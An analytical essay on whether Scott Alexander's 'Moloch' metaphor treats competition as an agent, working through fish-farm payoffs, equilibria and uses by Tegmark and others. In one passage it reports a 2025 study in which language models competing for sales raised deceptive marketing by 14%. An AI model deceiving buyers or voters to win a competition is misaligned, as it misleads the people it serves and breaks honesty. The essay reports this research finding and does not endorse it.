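# Does the Moloch metaphor treat competition as an agent?

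## The Moloch metaphor and the charge against it

"Moloch" is a name for competitions that leave every competitor worse off. The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the word this sense in his July 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, where he applied it to arms races, sweatshops and election campaigns, among other things. Writers who adopt the term can explain a bad outcome by saying that Moloch did it. Critics object that Moloch doesn't exist and that these outcomes come from people making separate decisions. They say that attributing the outcomes to a god mistakes a pattern for a thing, an error philosophers call reification. Defenders reply that the god is a figure of speech and that nobody takes it literally.

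### The god, the poem and the essay

The word Moloch occurs eight times in the standard Hebrew text of the Bible, five of them in Leviticus, which forbids the Israelites to give their children to Moloch. Readers have traditionally taken Moloch to be a Canaanite god. In 1935 the scholar Otto Eissfeldt argued from inscriptions in Punic, the language of Carthage, that the word meant a type of sacrifice. A growing number of scholars agree, though others still think Moloch was a god. If Eissfeldt was right, the word originally named a practice, and later readers personified it.

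By the nineteenth century writers were using the name for any cause that demanded too great a sacrifice. In *Allen Ginsberg*, an essay for Historical Materialism, Jairus Banaji quotes an example from Karl Marx's manuscripts of 1862, in which capital lent at compound interest "appears as a Moloch demanding the whole world as a sacrifice". Banaji then turns to Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" (written 1954–55), from which Alexander took the name. Part I laments the ruined "best minds" of Ginsberg's generation. Part II opens with the question of what sphinx of cement and aluminium broke open their skulls and ate their brains and imagination. The answer is Moloch, a word that occurs 39 times in that part. Ginsberg took the word from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), where a factory machine becomes a monster of that name, and the image from a drug vision in which the front of a San Francisco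 hotel turned into a monstrous face. His Moloch has a body made of institutions, with money for blood and armies for fingers.

Banaji reads this Moloch as capitalism, defined broadly enough to include the courts, the draft and the military. Alexander thought capitalism was a big part of Moloch but a poor fit for the whole. Ginsberg's picture of civilization "as an individual entity" had always impressed him.

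Alexander opens his essay by asking "what does it?" The earth could be fair and everyone on it glad and wise, yet there are prisons, smokestacks and asylums, so he reasons that something must be responsible. He credits the question to a work by C. S. Lewis called *Hierarchy of Philosophers*. The linguist Mark Liberman (2025) looked for that work and found only an archived page of philosophers' answers to ever shorter questions. He concluded in *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the blog Language Log, that the credit was a joke. The question itself is serious, and Alexander reads Ginsberg as answering that Moloch does it.

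Alexander uses a dialogue from the *Principia Discordia*, a mock scripture, to explain why the question is hard. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another. She asks what is wrong with that, if it is what they want to do. He says that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she tells him, "Then stop." That would be good advice for one person, but she is speaking to a great many, and none of them can stop on behalf of the rest.

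To show how people could be stuck in this way, Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving himself strong electric shocks, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Everyone, including the leaders, hates the arrangement, but it continues without a dictator because each person expects the others to kill him if he disobeys.

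Alexander admits that the case is contrived, and he follows it with fourteen others meant to be less so. He calls them "multipolar traps", situations in which several independent actors each gain by giving up something they all value, so that all of them end up worse off. In his account, people competing for some quantity, X, get a chance to sacrifice some other value for more of it. Those who take the chance prosper and those who refuse it drop out, until everybody left has made the sacrifice. Their relative positions are then roughly what they were before, but the value is gone. He repeatedly points out that the better arrangement is obvious from a "god's-eye-view", but that nobody inside the system can bring it about alone.

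The rest of the essay is about what holds such traps in check, and for how long. Alexander lists four restraints:

- spare resources, which let people afford things that do not help them compete;
- physical limits, such as a worker's need for food and sleep;
- the fact that firms and politicians win partly by giving customers and voters what they want;
- coordination, by which he means agreements with some means of enforcement, from criminal law down to schoolchildren who shun a cheat.

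He expects technology to weaken the first three, and he doubts that the fourth will keep up. He hopes people will build a machine far more intelligent than themselves that shares human values and tends the world as a gardener tends a garden. In these late passages he also writes most freely of Moloch as a character with plans of his own.

Liberman wondered why anyone would pick Moloch when the Bible has similar stories about Baal, Dagon and the golden calf. Alexander's answer is that parents gave their children to the fire in exchange for victory in war, just as a competitor in a multipolar trap gives up what he most values in exchange for an advantage. Liberman's interest came from a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, which used simulations to study language models competing for buyers, voters and readers. In the sales simulation, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive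 marketing. El and Zou named the result "Moloch's Bargain", and Liberman traced the name through their bibliography to Alexander.

### The fish farms

One of the fourteen examples is the easiest to check because it includes numbers. Alexander took it from a long piece he had written against libertarianism, the view that governments should interfere very little in people's dealings with one another. *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a rebuttal on the blog Nintil, dates that piece to 2010, with a revision in 2013. When Alexander reposted it as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), he added that it no longer completely reflected his views, though he did not think he had come to regard anything in it as outright false.

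A thousand identical fish farms, each with a different owner, share a lake. Each farm earns $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month. When all thousand farms pollute, none makes a profit. Then somebody invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. All the owners install one, the water clears, and each earns $700 a month.

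An owner called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and disconnects it. He now earns $999, which is the full $1,000 less the $1 that his own waste costs him, and everyone else earns $699. The others see his profits and start to disconnect their filters too. Once four hundred owners have disconnected, Steve earns $600, less than he did when everyone filtered, and the owners who still run filters earn $300.

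| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit of a farm without a filter | Monthly profit of a farm with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 999 | $1 | −$299 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

The row for 999 farms is not in Alexander's story, but it follows from his figures. They also imply that if *k* farms run no filter, each of those farms earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each of the others earns 700 − *k*. An owner who disconnects his filter raises the number of polluters to *k* + 1, so his profit goes from 700 − *k* to 999 − *k*. He gains $299 whatever *k* is, because he saves $300 on the filter and loses $1 to his own waste. The other 999 owners lose $1 each. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected their filters, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they had at the start, but no single owner can earn more by switching his filter back on.

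Steve foresees this and proposes a pact to run the filters. Everybody signs except Mike, who then earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and other owners start turning off their filters again. Alexander concludes that a self-interested owner never has a reason to run a filter. Such an owner has some reason to sign a pact that binds everyone, but often a stronger reason to stay out and let the others sign. Alexander thinks a government could easily solve the problem because it can make Mike follow the rule too.

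### Personification and reification

Personifying a thing or a process means speaking of it as if it were a person, whether or not the speaker believes it is one. Sailors personify the sea when they call it angry. Reification is the mistake of treating an abstraction, or a pattern in what people do, as a thing with powers of its own.

Two older accounts of the mistake bear on Moloch, and they differ on where the mistake lies. In *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead described a "Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness", the error of "mistaking the abstract for the concrete". In his example from physics, scientists had found it useful to think of a bit of matter as simply located at one place and one time, without reference to anything elsewhere. Whitehead accepted that the idea was useful, but objected when people forgot that they had reached it by leaving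 things out and treated what remained as what the world is really made of.

Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), discuss the reification of institutions. In their account, reification happens when people forget that they made their own social world and come to see a human product, such as a rank or a marriage custom, as a fact of nature, a result of cosmic law or the will of a god. How solid an institution feels matters less to Berger and Luckmann than whether people still know that human beings made it and could make it differently.

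Someone can personify a pattern without making either error. Suppose that a man who lives by the lake says that Moloch fouled it. He has personified a thousand separate decisions about filters. If he then explains that each owner was $299 a month better off without a filter, and that the county could change this with a fine, he is reasoning about the owners and their finances, and his explanation would work just as well without the name. But if he concludes that it is useless to talk to the owners or the county because Moloch will ruin the lake whatever they do, he has reified the pattern by giving it a power beyond that of the people who produce it.

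People who never mention a god can make the same mistake. A neighbour who says that market conditions dictated the end of the filters may have forgotten the owners as completely as someone who blames Moloch.

Whether someone has reified an abstraction depends on the setting as well as the wording. Bradley Dowden writes in the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that it is appropriate for a poet to treat hope or nature as a being with intentions, but not for a scientist making a scientific claim. By that standard, "Howl" is acceptable because it is a poem. Alexander's essay is harder to classify because he quotes the poem between passages of game theory and presents the whole essay as an account of why institutions fail.

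### What critics claim and what Alexander replies

People who say the Moloch metaphor reifies competition may be making any of three complaints. Each calls for different evidence, and a reader could accept one and reject the others.

One claim is about goals. Fish farmers have goals, such as paying the mortgage. According to this claim, a writer who says that Moloch wanted the lake dirty invents a goal that no one has and attributes it to a process that has no goals. This is a severe form of Whitehead's error, because it treats an abstraction as having a will as well as existing.

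The hidden-choices claim is closer to Berger and Luckmann. Steve disconnected his filter, Mike refused to sign, and some official, presumably, could have made filters compulsory and did not. "Moloch fouled the lake" mentions none of these people, and the critic worries that someone who talks this way will stop looking for them. Alexander gives the critic some support when he writes that Moloch sets business practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter". At least one reader drew a similar conclusion, commenting on *Meditations on Moloch* at the Effective Altruism Forum that "so much of what's wrong with the world is the fault of no one", and that having the name "Moloch" for the dynamics at work had helped to change their outlook fundamentally.

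According to the distortion claim, the metaphor does practical harm because people who think in terms of Moloch misjudge what is wrong and what would help. They see an enemy too large for ordinary measures and look for an equally large remedy. Alexander ends by saying that only another god can kill Moloch, but on his own figures a fine of $300 a month would be enough to keep the filters running. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, another reply on the Nintil blog, accuses him of being too pessimistic and says that niceness can win after all if he relaxes "his apparent assumption of 100% selfish behaviour" to something like 95%. That reply challenges the essay's assumptions, and its objection would stand even if Alexander had never mentioned a god. A critic of the metaphor has to add that the name helped to produce the pessimism or made the assumption easier to miss.

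Alexander anticipated at least part of this. After giving Ginsberg's answer, he says it is powerful because picturing the system as an agent shows more sharply "the degree to which the system isn't an agent". He doesn't claim the answer is correct, since "nobody literally thinks an ancient Carthaginian demon causes everything". In the country of electric shocks, for example, a reader who asks who is doing this will look for a tyrant who wants the shocks to continue, and will find no such person among the citizens. He might not have noticed that absence if he had started with a table of payoffs. Elsewhere in the essay, Alexander makes the same point without imagining an agent when he says that incentives shape institutions as terrain shapes a river, and that nobody designed the course of either.

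This defence claims that none of the writers believes in the demon and that the metaphor gives readers a clearer view of a system nobody controls. The comment on the Effective Altruism Forum could support either side. A defender can point out that the reader came away believing in no demon and blaming no villain, as Alexander intended. A critic who holds the hidden-choices claim would say that the name makes it too easy to conclude that the outcome is "the fault of no one".

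## Working out what a sentence about Moloch claims

A writer who doesn't believe in the demon can still make an argument that works only if it exists. Readers can check for this by asking what would have to be true for each sentence to be true. "Moloch fouled the lake", said about the fish farms, has three readings that differ widely in how much they claim.

On the most modest reading, "Moloch" is short for "competition between these parties over this prize". In the fish farm example, the parties are the thousand owners, the prize is the $299 a month that each gains by disconnecting his filter, and they lose the clean lake. Someone who means this could say the same thing without the name, at greater length.

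He might instead mean that the process has an as-if goal, a quantity that it tends to increase although nothing in the process aims at it. If so, abandoning the filters was only the first way the farms happened to find to cut costs, and he is also predicting that they will tend to cut costs in whatever other ways are open to them.

Or he might mean that there is an agent, a system that has goals and uses some picture of the world to pursue them. That would mean something wanted the lake dirty, apart from anything the owners wanted, and worked out how to make it dirty.

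The bolder readings can include the modest one, because an agent that wants low costs will also tend to produce them, and may do so by setting the owners against one another. It seems fair to choose the most modest reading that preserves a speaker's point, and to try a bolder one only when the point depends on it.

### A test for each reading

We can test whether "Moloch" is an abbreviation by replacing it with a plain description. "Moloch fouled the lake" becomes "A thousand owners, each of whom saved $300 a month by disconnecting his filter and lost $1 to his own waste, fouled the lake." The new sentence is longer and less frightening, but it keeps all the information that an owner or a county official could use.

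Sometimes we can't replace "Moloch" with the competition it stands for. The speaker may be unable to say who is competing for what, in which case he hasn't explained anything yet. Or the verb may not fit the new subject. It makes sense to say that a competition for $299 a month polluted a lake, but not that it gloated about it.

We can test for an as-if goal by asking whether the speaker is making a prediction that depends on goal-like behaviour. The easiest way is to imagine closing the route that the process took. If the county seals every filter so that it can't be switched off, the abbreviation gives no reason to expect anything further, because the gain it described has gone. Someone who expects the owners to start saving money in another way that dirties the water, perhaps with cheaper feed, is treating low cost as something the process steers towards. That prediction may well be right,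 and we can check it without assuming that a god exists.

The last test is whether the sentence requires Moloch to have beliefs, cunning or intent. Verbs are a weak clue, since people say that water wants to run downhill without being misunderstood. It helps to ask whether keeping information from Moloch would make a difference. If the county kept its plan for a fine secret, the owners couldn't prepare for it. Keeping the plan secret from Moloch as well would achieve nothing more unless Moloch could also learn of it and prepare. Advice that makes sense only if Moloch can find things out and change its behaviour requires Moloch to be an agent.

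These tests show what a speaker is committed to, but not that he is wrong. Some writers do hold that social processes are literally agents.

### Alexander's wording

Near the start of his essay, Alexander says that nobody literally thinks a demon causes everything. Much of what he writes later is hard to reconcile with this if read literally. The paraphrases below are in plain language and keep as much of each point as possible.

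| Alexander's wording | A plain version |
|---|---|
| "Business practices are set by Moloch" | In a sufficiently intense competition, firms that refuse a profitable practice lose their place to firms that adopt it. |
| The rulers of the universe "want us dead" | Competition gives nobody a reason to protect people whom the competitors no longer need. |
| "Blind idiotic processes" that "fully intend" to deny us a galaxy | No competitor can promise on behalf of all the others to leave anything alone. |
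| "Only another god can kill Moloch" | Only a power able to suppress every competitor can end such traps for good. |

Alexander supplies the first plain version himself. Just before the sentence about business practices, he says that capitalists are sometimes greedy, but that at other times they are in a competition so intense that anyone who holds back will lose out to someone who doesn't. Moloch adds no further cause to that account. What does change is the scope. The plain version applies "other times" and only where competition is sufficiently intense, while the sentence about Moloch covers business practices in general. Its ending also has an odd implication if one takes it literally. By saying that "no one else" has a choice, Alexander counts Moloch as somebody who does. (Whether the firms really lack a choice is a separate question, and a matter of fact.)

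"Want us dead" is harder to translate, because hostility and indifference would have different effects. Alexander's example of a coffee plantation shows the difference. The Ethiopian plantation must compete with others to survive. If the quality of its coffee falls too far, Americans will stop buying it, and if wages fall too far, Ethiopians will refuse to work there. Then the growers discover a pesticide that raises the yield but makes customers sick without their knowing why. Or a baby boom leaves five workers competing for every job, or somebody invents a robot that picks coffee. Each change removes a reason the growers had for treating people decently, and they stop doing so.

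The plantation is indifferent to its customers. It poisons them when doing so is profitable, whereas an owner who wanted them dead would do it even at a loss. Elsewhere in the essay Alexander says that evolution "doesn't care". Making the harmful option unprofitable is enough to stop an indifferent competitor, but an enemy would look for another way to do the harm. If Alexander meant "want us dead" literally, he would be contradicting his own account of how competition destroys things. The surrounding text suggests he didn't mean it literally. He tells readers to call the rulers "Moloch, Gnon, whatever" (Gnon is the writer Nick Land's name for nature and nature's God), and someone who had discovered a real conspiracy would presumably care more about the conspirators' names.

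Alexander mentions the galaxy because the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a deal in which humans keep a small preserve and something else gets the rest of the universe. Alexander replies that Moloch can't agree even to that. Rats overrunning an island don't set aside a corner where a few of them can go on making art, he says, and cancer cells don't spare the lungs just because the body needs oxygen. In both examples, nobody is in a position to make the agreement. So "can't agree" is literally true, because there is no Moloch to agree. "Fully intend" is therefore a joke, and Alexander makes this obvious by calling the same processes blind and idiotic in the same sentence.

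In a less colourful passage, Alexander predicts that capitalism and democracy will "figure out ways to route around their inconvenient dependence on human values". The prediction is serious and depends on goal-like behaviour, though "figure out" could be taken as another joke. He leads up to it with the example of a slave owner who wants to spend less on food and get more hours of work. The owner finds that starved and exhausted slaves produce less, so the limits of the human body limit his cruelty. Alexander then imagines technology removing the obstacles. A food substitute and a drug that keeps people awake deal with hunger and sleep, and satellite tracking deals with escape. Each time an obstacle goes, the owner carries on in the same direction.

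Alexander predicts that competitors will keep finding ways past whatever currently restrains them. That prediction is more than an abbreviation of "Slave owners compete for profit," which describes only what the owners do now. He is treating the competition as if it had a goal, but this doesn't require an agent beyond the competitors, because the owners and inventors can find those ways themselves. Only evidence about competitions can settle whether they in fact behave this way.

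Alexander often finishes explaining something before he brings in the god, so the explanation doesn't depend on it. Looking down on Las Vegas from a tall building, he asks why such a place exists. He puts it down to a quirk in the brain's reward circuits, uneven regulation and Schelling points, which are the options people settle on because each expects the others to. He says that he "saw Moloch" there only after giving this explanation, and after warning readers that he is about to leave the "boring game theory stuff" for something close to a mystical experience.

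The best evidence that the metaphor treats competition as an agent is the essay's ending, where Alexander says that only another god can kill Moloch. But his argument for this doesn't require Moloch to have a mind. The people who enforce agreements are competing for jobs and status themselves, and a well-run society still faces competition from outsiders, whereas the machine he hopes for might be able to suppress all competitors permanently.

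The call to kill Moloch assumes that the traps have a common solution, and attributing them all to one god makes this seem more obvious than it is. In Alexander's own account, the immune system holds back cancer, while governments prevent arms races inside their borders by monopolizing force. Without the god, his conclusion depends entirely on his reasons for thinking that these separate remedies will all eventually fail.

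The defenders have the better case that Alexander doesn't believe Moloch is a real agent. His remarks about what Moloch wants can be put plainly, as he often does in the essay itself, and his conclusions don't depend on anyone wanting those outcomes. But critics can fairly complain that the figurative versions are more sweeping than the plain ones. People who remember only "Business practices are set by Moloch" will remember a bigger claim than the one he argued for.

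### Tegmark's clever trick

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Soon afterwards, Tegmark talked about the race between AI companies in *Max Tegmark: The Case for Halting AI Development* (2023), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast.

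One of Tegmark's answers puzzled the sociologist Mark Carrigan, who wrote about it in a blog post, *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse ...* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). Tegmark had said that "Moloch is tricking us into doing it", and that the trick is so clever that although we see it, "we still have no choice but to fall for it".

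Carrigan complains that Tegmark "simply refuses to talk about capitalism". He says Tegmark uses folklore to explain why companies compete, when he could have used political economy or even mainstream economics. Carrigan grants that at some points in the interview "Moloch" is basically a synonym for capitalist competition. At others, he says, Tegmark uses the word mystically, treating people's destructive motives as expressions of Moloch's influence. Carrigan is "pretty certain" that Tegmark is in a real sense treating Moloch as a force in the social world, and not using it as a deliberate allegory.

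Taken by itself, Tegmark's sentence about the trick does need an agent, because tricking someone means intending them to believe something false, and a competition for market share has no intentions. But he also says that we see the trick and fall for it anyway, so nobody holds a false belief and nobody has been fooled. Steve was in the same position at the lake. Tegmark appears to mean that each company can see that the race is dangerous for everyone but still expects to do worse by stopping alone than by carrying on.

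An automatically generated summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode supports this reading, though its wording may not reliably match Tegmark's. In the summary, he calls Moloch a "game theory monster" that pits people against each other, and gives overfishing and influencers' beauty filters as examples. He describes the heads of the big AI companies as idealists caught in a race to the bottom. He says an executive who wanted to slow down couldn't do it alone, because shareholders could replace him, and social media companies couldn't switch to a less manipulative algorithm without losing revenue to competitors. He also says that people have fought Moloch before, including with arms control treaties, and that a pause would work if outside pressure made all the major developers stop together.

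All of this makes sense if Moloch is shorthand for competition, but very little of it would if he were a trickster. A treaty binds the countries that sign it, and a coordinated pause changes what each company can expect from the others. Tegmark never proposes any action against Moloch himself. The show notes for the Lex Fridman Podcast episode also list Alexander's essay, so listeners could look up what "Moloch" stood for.

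Six days before the letter came out, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute released a podcast episode called *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), with a segment explaining the term. But the letter never mentions Moloch, as Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec point out in *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the people who signed it. The letter describes AI labs "locked in an out-of-control race". So when the institute wanted to persuade the general public, it substituted a description of the race for the name Moloch, and this did not weaken its demand for a pause.

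This makes Carrigan's objection weaker than he supposed, but part of it still holds. If the summary is roughly right, Tegmark did talk about shareholders, revenue and market share, so he can hardly have refused to discuss how capitalist firms behave. Some of his examples also fall outside capitalism, since countries race to build weapons without selling anything. Still, "us" includes many people who don't run AI companies. The plain description has to name the companies, and anyone who names them will probably want to know who owns them and who could order them to stop. Unlike talk of Moloch, talk of capitalism invites those questions.

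Merely changing the noun wouldn't be enough, though. "Capitalism is tricking us into doing it" needs an agent just as much.

### The people who signed the letter

Struckman and Kupiec were MIT students who wrote their study for a course, and it hasn't been peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, along with nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT, and asked for half-hour interviews or, from people who had no time to talk, a completed form. They got 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke to 21 signatories in person. They acknowledge that the sample is extremely small and biased, and that by design it excludes everyone who disagreed with the letter enough not to sign.

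Hardly anyone signed the letter seriously hoping for a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of it warn about. They wanted to slow the field down and get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few companies, and systems that nobody understands.

Struckman and Kupiec report that Tegmark was the only signatory to name Moloch, and they cite his interview with Fridman for this. The other uses of the name are their own. They open with lines from "Howl" and use the name throughout, in phrases such as "Moloch-fueled forces", so a reader could easily think that the signatories blame Moloch. They do say that some signatories largely blame the systemic pressures that Moloch represents, but this is an interpretation of what those people told them.

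Their phrases about Moloch don't all mean the same thing. When they write that Moloch forces companies to release models quickly, "competition" can replace "Moloch" without changing the meaning. That substitution fails in "systemic complexities at Moloch's command", because competition is part of the system and nothing separate is left to command it. They add the same extra layer in describing Tegmark's view, where competition causes the breakneck pace of AI development and Moloch is responsible for the competition. The second step explains nothing if "Moloch" means competition.

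The signatories' own words are more informative, partly because they disagree. Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT, said it was all happening because of competition, which he attributed to money and to "market and evolutionary forces and incentives toward power". The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers thought the companies didn't want to destroy the world, and that a pause was unlikely partly because they didn't trust one another to keep to it. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, emphasized ambition. He thought developers had a "once-in-a-lifetime chance to be the person that delivers Artificial General Intelligence", and doubted they would let researchers or ethicists get in the way.

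If Kuipers is right, a company might accept a pause once it had good reason to think its rivals would stop too. If Perilli is right, some of the people in charge would want to go ahead anyway, because they would lose their place in history by pausing. "Moloch-driven" fits both explanations, so a reader can't tell from the phrase alone which one the writer means.

### Shorter uses

The name "Moloch's Bargain" in El and Zou's paper is clearly an abbreviation for a trade-off that they measured. Anyone who dislikes the name can cite the percentages instead.

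The introduction to *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom*, an article by the neuroscientist Ken Mogi, is nearly as clear, apart from one slip. It defines Moloch as a dynamic between competing groups in which the best local strategy does wider harm. It then says that social media addiction, nuclear stockpiles and the race towards dangerous AI all have "Molochian dynamics to blame". If that means only that competition caused them, as bad weather can be to blame for a late train, the name is still an abbreviation. But the dynamic in an AI race is the race itself, so blaming the dynamic doesn't explain how the race started.

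Including Alexander, Tegmark, and Struckman and Kupiec, that makes five uses of the metaphor. In all five, the abbreviation is enough for most of what the writer or speaker wants to say, though Alexander's forecast also needs an as-if goal. These uses can't show how people in general use the word, because the sample is tiny and some of the uses aren't independent. El and Zou cite Alexander, and Struckman and Kupiec cite Tegmark.

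Liv Boeree, the former poker player who appeared on the institute's podcast, would make a sixth. On another podcast, Clearer Thinking, she said that Moloch had become synonymous with "misaligned game theoretic incentives", and gave the example of countries that spend more and more of their national income on weapons. She plainly uses the name as an abbreviation. But she also describes the incentives as short-term, which suggests that the competitors are short-sighted and that more patience might help. Patience wouldn't help at the lake, at least as long as one owner's filter doesn't influence what the others do, because Steve gains his $299 every month, however far ahead he looks. So even a speaker who uses the name purely as shorthand can misdescribe the incentives it stands for.

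## Restating the claim without the name

Replacing "Moloch" with "competition" is an improvement, but a county official still wouldn't know what to do about the lake. A useful restatement specifies who is competing, for what, what each of them gives up, and what keeps the arrangement going. People who blame Moloch can usually supply all but the last, and the remedy depends on it. At the lake, each owner gains by polluting. In the country of electric shocks, people obey because the others would kill them for stopping. On the island of rats that Alexander also describes, no rat changes its behaviour, but some kinds of rat leave more descendants than others.

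### Polluting pays whatever the others do

An owner gains $299 a month by not filtering, whatever the others do, so even owners who trust one another need a way to enforce a promise to filter.

A county fine would work, but other arrangements could also work with Alexander's figures. Mike profited from staying out of the Filter Pact because it took effect without him. If the owners instead drew up an enforceable contract that bound nobody until all thousand had signed, Mike would earn $700 by signing and nothing by refusing, since without the contract everybody pollutes. (One stubborn owner could still block the contract or demand payment for signing.) Running one more filter costs $300 and saves $1 at every farm on the lake, so anyone who owned more than 300 of the farms would filter their waste even without a fine or a contract.

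*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* gives a business example of this last escape. PayPal and its rival X.com were fighting each other when both began to fear the technology bubble, and in March 2000 they agreed to merge. The post also argues that most real dilemmas are repeated, and that people who expect to meet again can usually cooperate. That could work at the lake if the owners agreed to all disconnect the month after anyone did. Steve would gain $299 once and then lose $700 every month. But he would have to believe that the others would ruin themselves to punish him, and everyone's income would depend on the least reliable of a thousand owners.

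### Stopping is safe if everyone stops

In the country of electric shocks, the only benefit citizens get from shocking themselves for eight hours a day is safety from one another. Each has a reason to kill anyone who breaks the rules, even someone he agrees with, because the others would otherwise kill him too.

A two-person example is enough to show how this differs from the lake example. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. The first number in each cell is for citizen A and the second is for citizen B.

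| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | −10, 1 |
| **A continues** | 1, −10 | 1, 1 |

If both continue, neither will stop, because stopping alone would take either one from 1 to −10. Once both have stopped, starting again alone would take either one from 4 to 1, so they have no reason to do it. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The lake example has only one equilibrium, in which everyone pollutes.

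The shocks continue because of what each citizen expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) to him on average, and continuing is worth 1. Stopping is better once *p* exceeds 11/14, or about 79%. An announcement that everybody hears and believes could therefore end the shocks overnight, with no need for police afterwards, though the same announcement would achieve nothing at the lake.

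*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* proposes a way to get there without a public announcement. Somebody tells his family over a private dinner that the system is nonsense. They agree and won't kill a relative, so the rule lapses in that house. They then talk to friends one at a time until it has lapsed everywhere. The post admits to adding families and friendships that Alexander left out. The proposal relies heavily on them, because a person can be 79% sure of his sister long before he can be 79% sure of the country. The speaker still takes a risk with each new group, since speaking against the rules is itself a capital offence. The post suggests religious sects and regimes like North Korea's as the nearest real cases because they control what people know.

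Some of Alexander's other examples could work either way. In *Meditations on Moloch* he says that countries buy weapons because a country that spends too little risks invasion by a neighbour that spent more. If a government would still want an army when it was certain its neighbour had disarmed, perhaps to take some of the neighbour's territory, it is like a fish farmer, and a treaty will need penalties for as long as it lasts. If it arms only out of fear, it is like a citizen giving himself shocks, and inspectors who show each side what the other is doing may be enough. A diplomat told only that Moloch causes arms races wouldn't know which of these motives a treaty has to address.

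### No rat has to change its mind

In Alexander's example, rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until there are ten thousand of them and no room for more. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out.

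Suppose that the artless rats begin as 1% of the population and multiply 5% faster per generation than the artists, and that young rats always take after their parents. The ratio of artless rats to artists starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5% each generation. It has to grow 99-fold for the two groups to be equal, which takes log 99 ÷ log 1.05, or about 94 generations. After another 94 generations the artless rats are 99% of the population, even if every artist loved art all its life.

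This is selection, in which a population changes because some types survive or multiply more than others. Persuasion is much less effective against selection than against a convention. If a preacher converted all but 1% of the rats back to art, half of them would be artless again after 94 generations. To stop the process, somebody has to remove the 5% advantage or prevent the young from taking after their parents.

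One reader of Alexander's essay used Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families, to show how much inheritance matters. If each couple has ten children and all of them stay, the movement grows fivefold in a generation. But if 80% leave, as the reader assumed, two remain to replace each couple and the movement doesn't grow.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the rats could agree to limit their consumption and punish any that broke the agreement, or divide the island into private plots and limit their families there. Alexander had already described sects that try to save the island's food and lose out to sects that put the same effort into eating. The agreement can survive this competition only if offenders lose more from punishment than their 5% advantage plus whatever the law-abiding rats lose by enforcing it. The plots need similar protection, since the post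 itself says they work only while rats respect one another's rights.

### Where the essay changes mechanism

In the third of Alexander's fourteen examples, competing fish farmers change their choices, while in the fourth, rats on an island are replaced by better competitors. The fifth example, capitalism, combines the two processes. A sweatshop owner might like to pay his workers more but would go bankrupt if he did. Alexander then compares companies to the rats, "who gradually lose all values except sheer competition". But the rat population lost those values because the rats that held them died, not because any individual rat changed.

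In the same sentence, companies must abandon every value except profit "or else be outcompeted". A manager who abandons a value can reverse that decision when the law changes, but changing the law won't bring back a company that went bankrupt and was replaced. Managers can also change course faster, since they can copy a rival's trick next week without waiting for anything like 94 generations.

Alexander's general principle, that those who refuse the sacrifice die out, fits his rat example better than his lake example. By his figures, the owners who still filter start losing money only after more than 700 others have disconnected their filters. The lake is dirty well before then because owners have chosen to stop filtering, while all of them are still in business.

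*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects to the comparison between capitalism and evolution for a related reason. Evolution works by blind trial and error, whereas people in firms can learn from one another and prepare for a shortage before it arrives. That seems right, and because competitors can learn and plan, they have a chance to agree on limits, while evolving rats don't. Competitors can also foresee profitable abuses that no one has tried yet.

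A different problem with the sweatshop example, according to the post, is that the owners don't seem to care much about their workers, so the low standards may simply reflect what the owners prefer. If so, they aren't giving anything up, and an agreement among them wouldn't help because none of them wants better conditions. Somebody would have to give them a reason to improve conditions.

Alexander's coffee growers use a pesticide that makes their customers sick. *Moloch*, a response from a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, points out that the growers profit only while the customers don't know. A journalist could end the abuse by publishing the story. The owners at the lake already know about the pollution, so an article would change little there.

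The same response questions whether competitors must sacrifice everything that doesn't help them win. Voters reward a good appearance, but they also punish badly inept leaders. Competition may remove substance altogether if candidates can make up for having none by looking better, but it can't if voters insist on at least some of each. So a restatement should also specify how much of the sacrificed value a competitor can do without and still win.

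### Yudkowsky's breakdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence, made a more ambitious attempt to replace the name with causes in "Moloch's Toolbox" (2017), a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. His main example is babies who must be fed through a vein because of digestive problems. American hospitals used a formula with fat from soybean oil, and babies on it suffered liver and brain damage. Yudkowsky cites a small trial in babies whose livers were already damaged. Three of the 42 who received fish oil died and one needed a liver transplant, compared with twelve who died and six who needed transplants among the 49 who stayed on soybean oil. Yet by his account, it was illegal for years to sell the fish oil formula across state lines.

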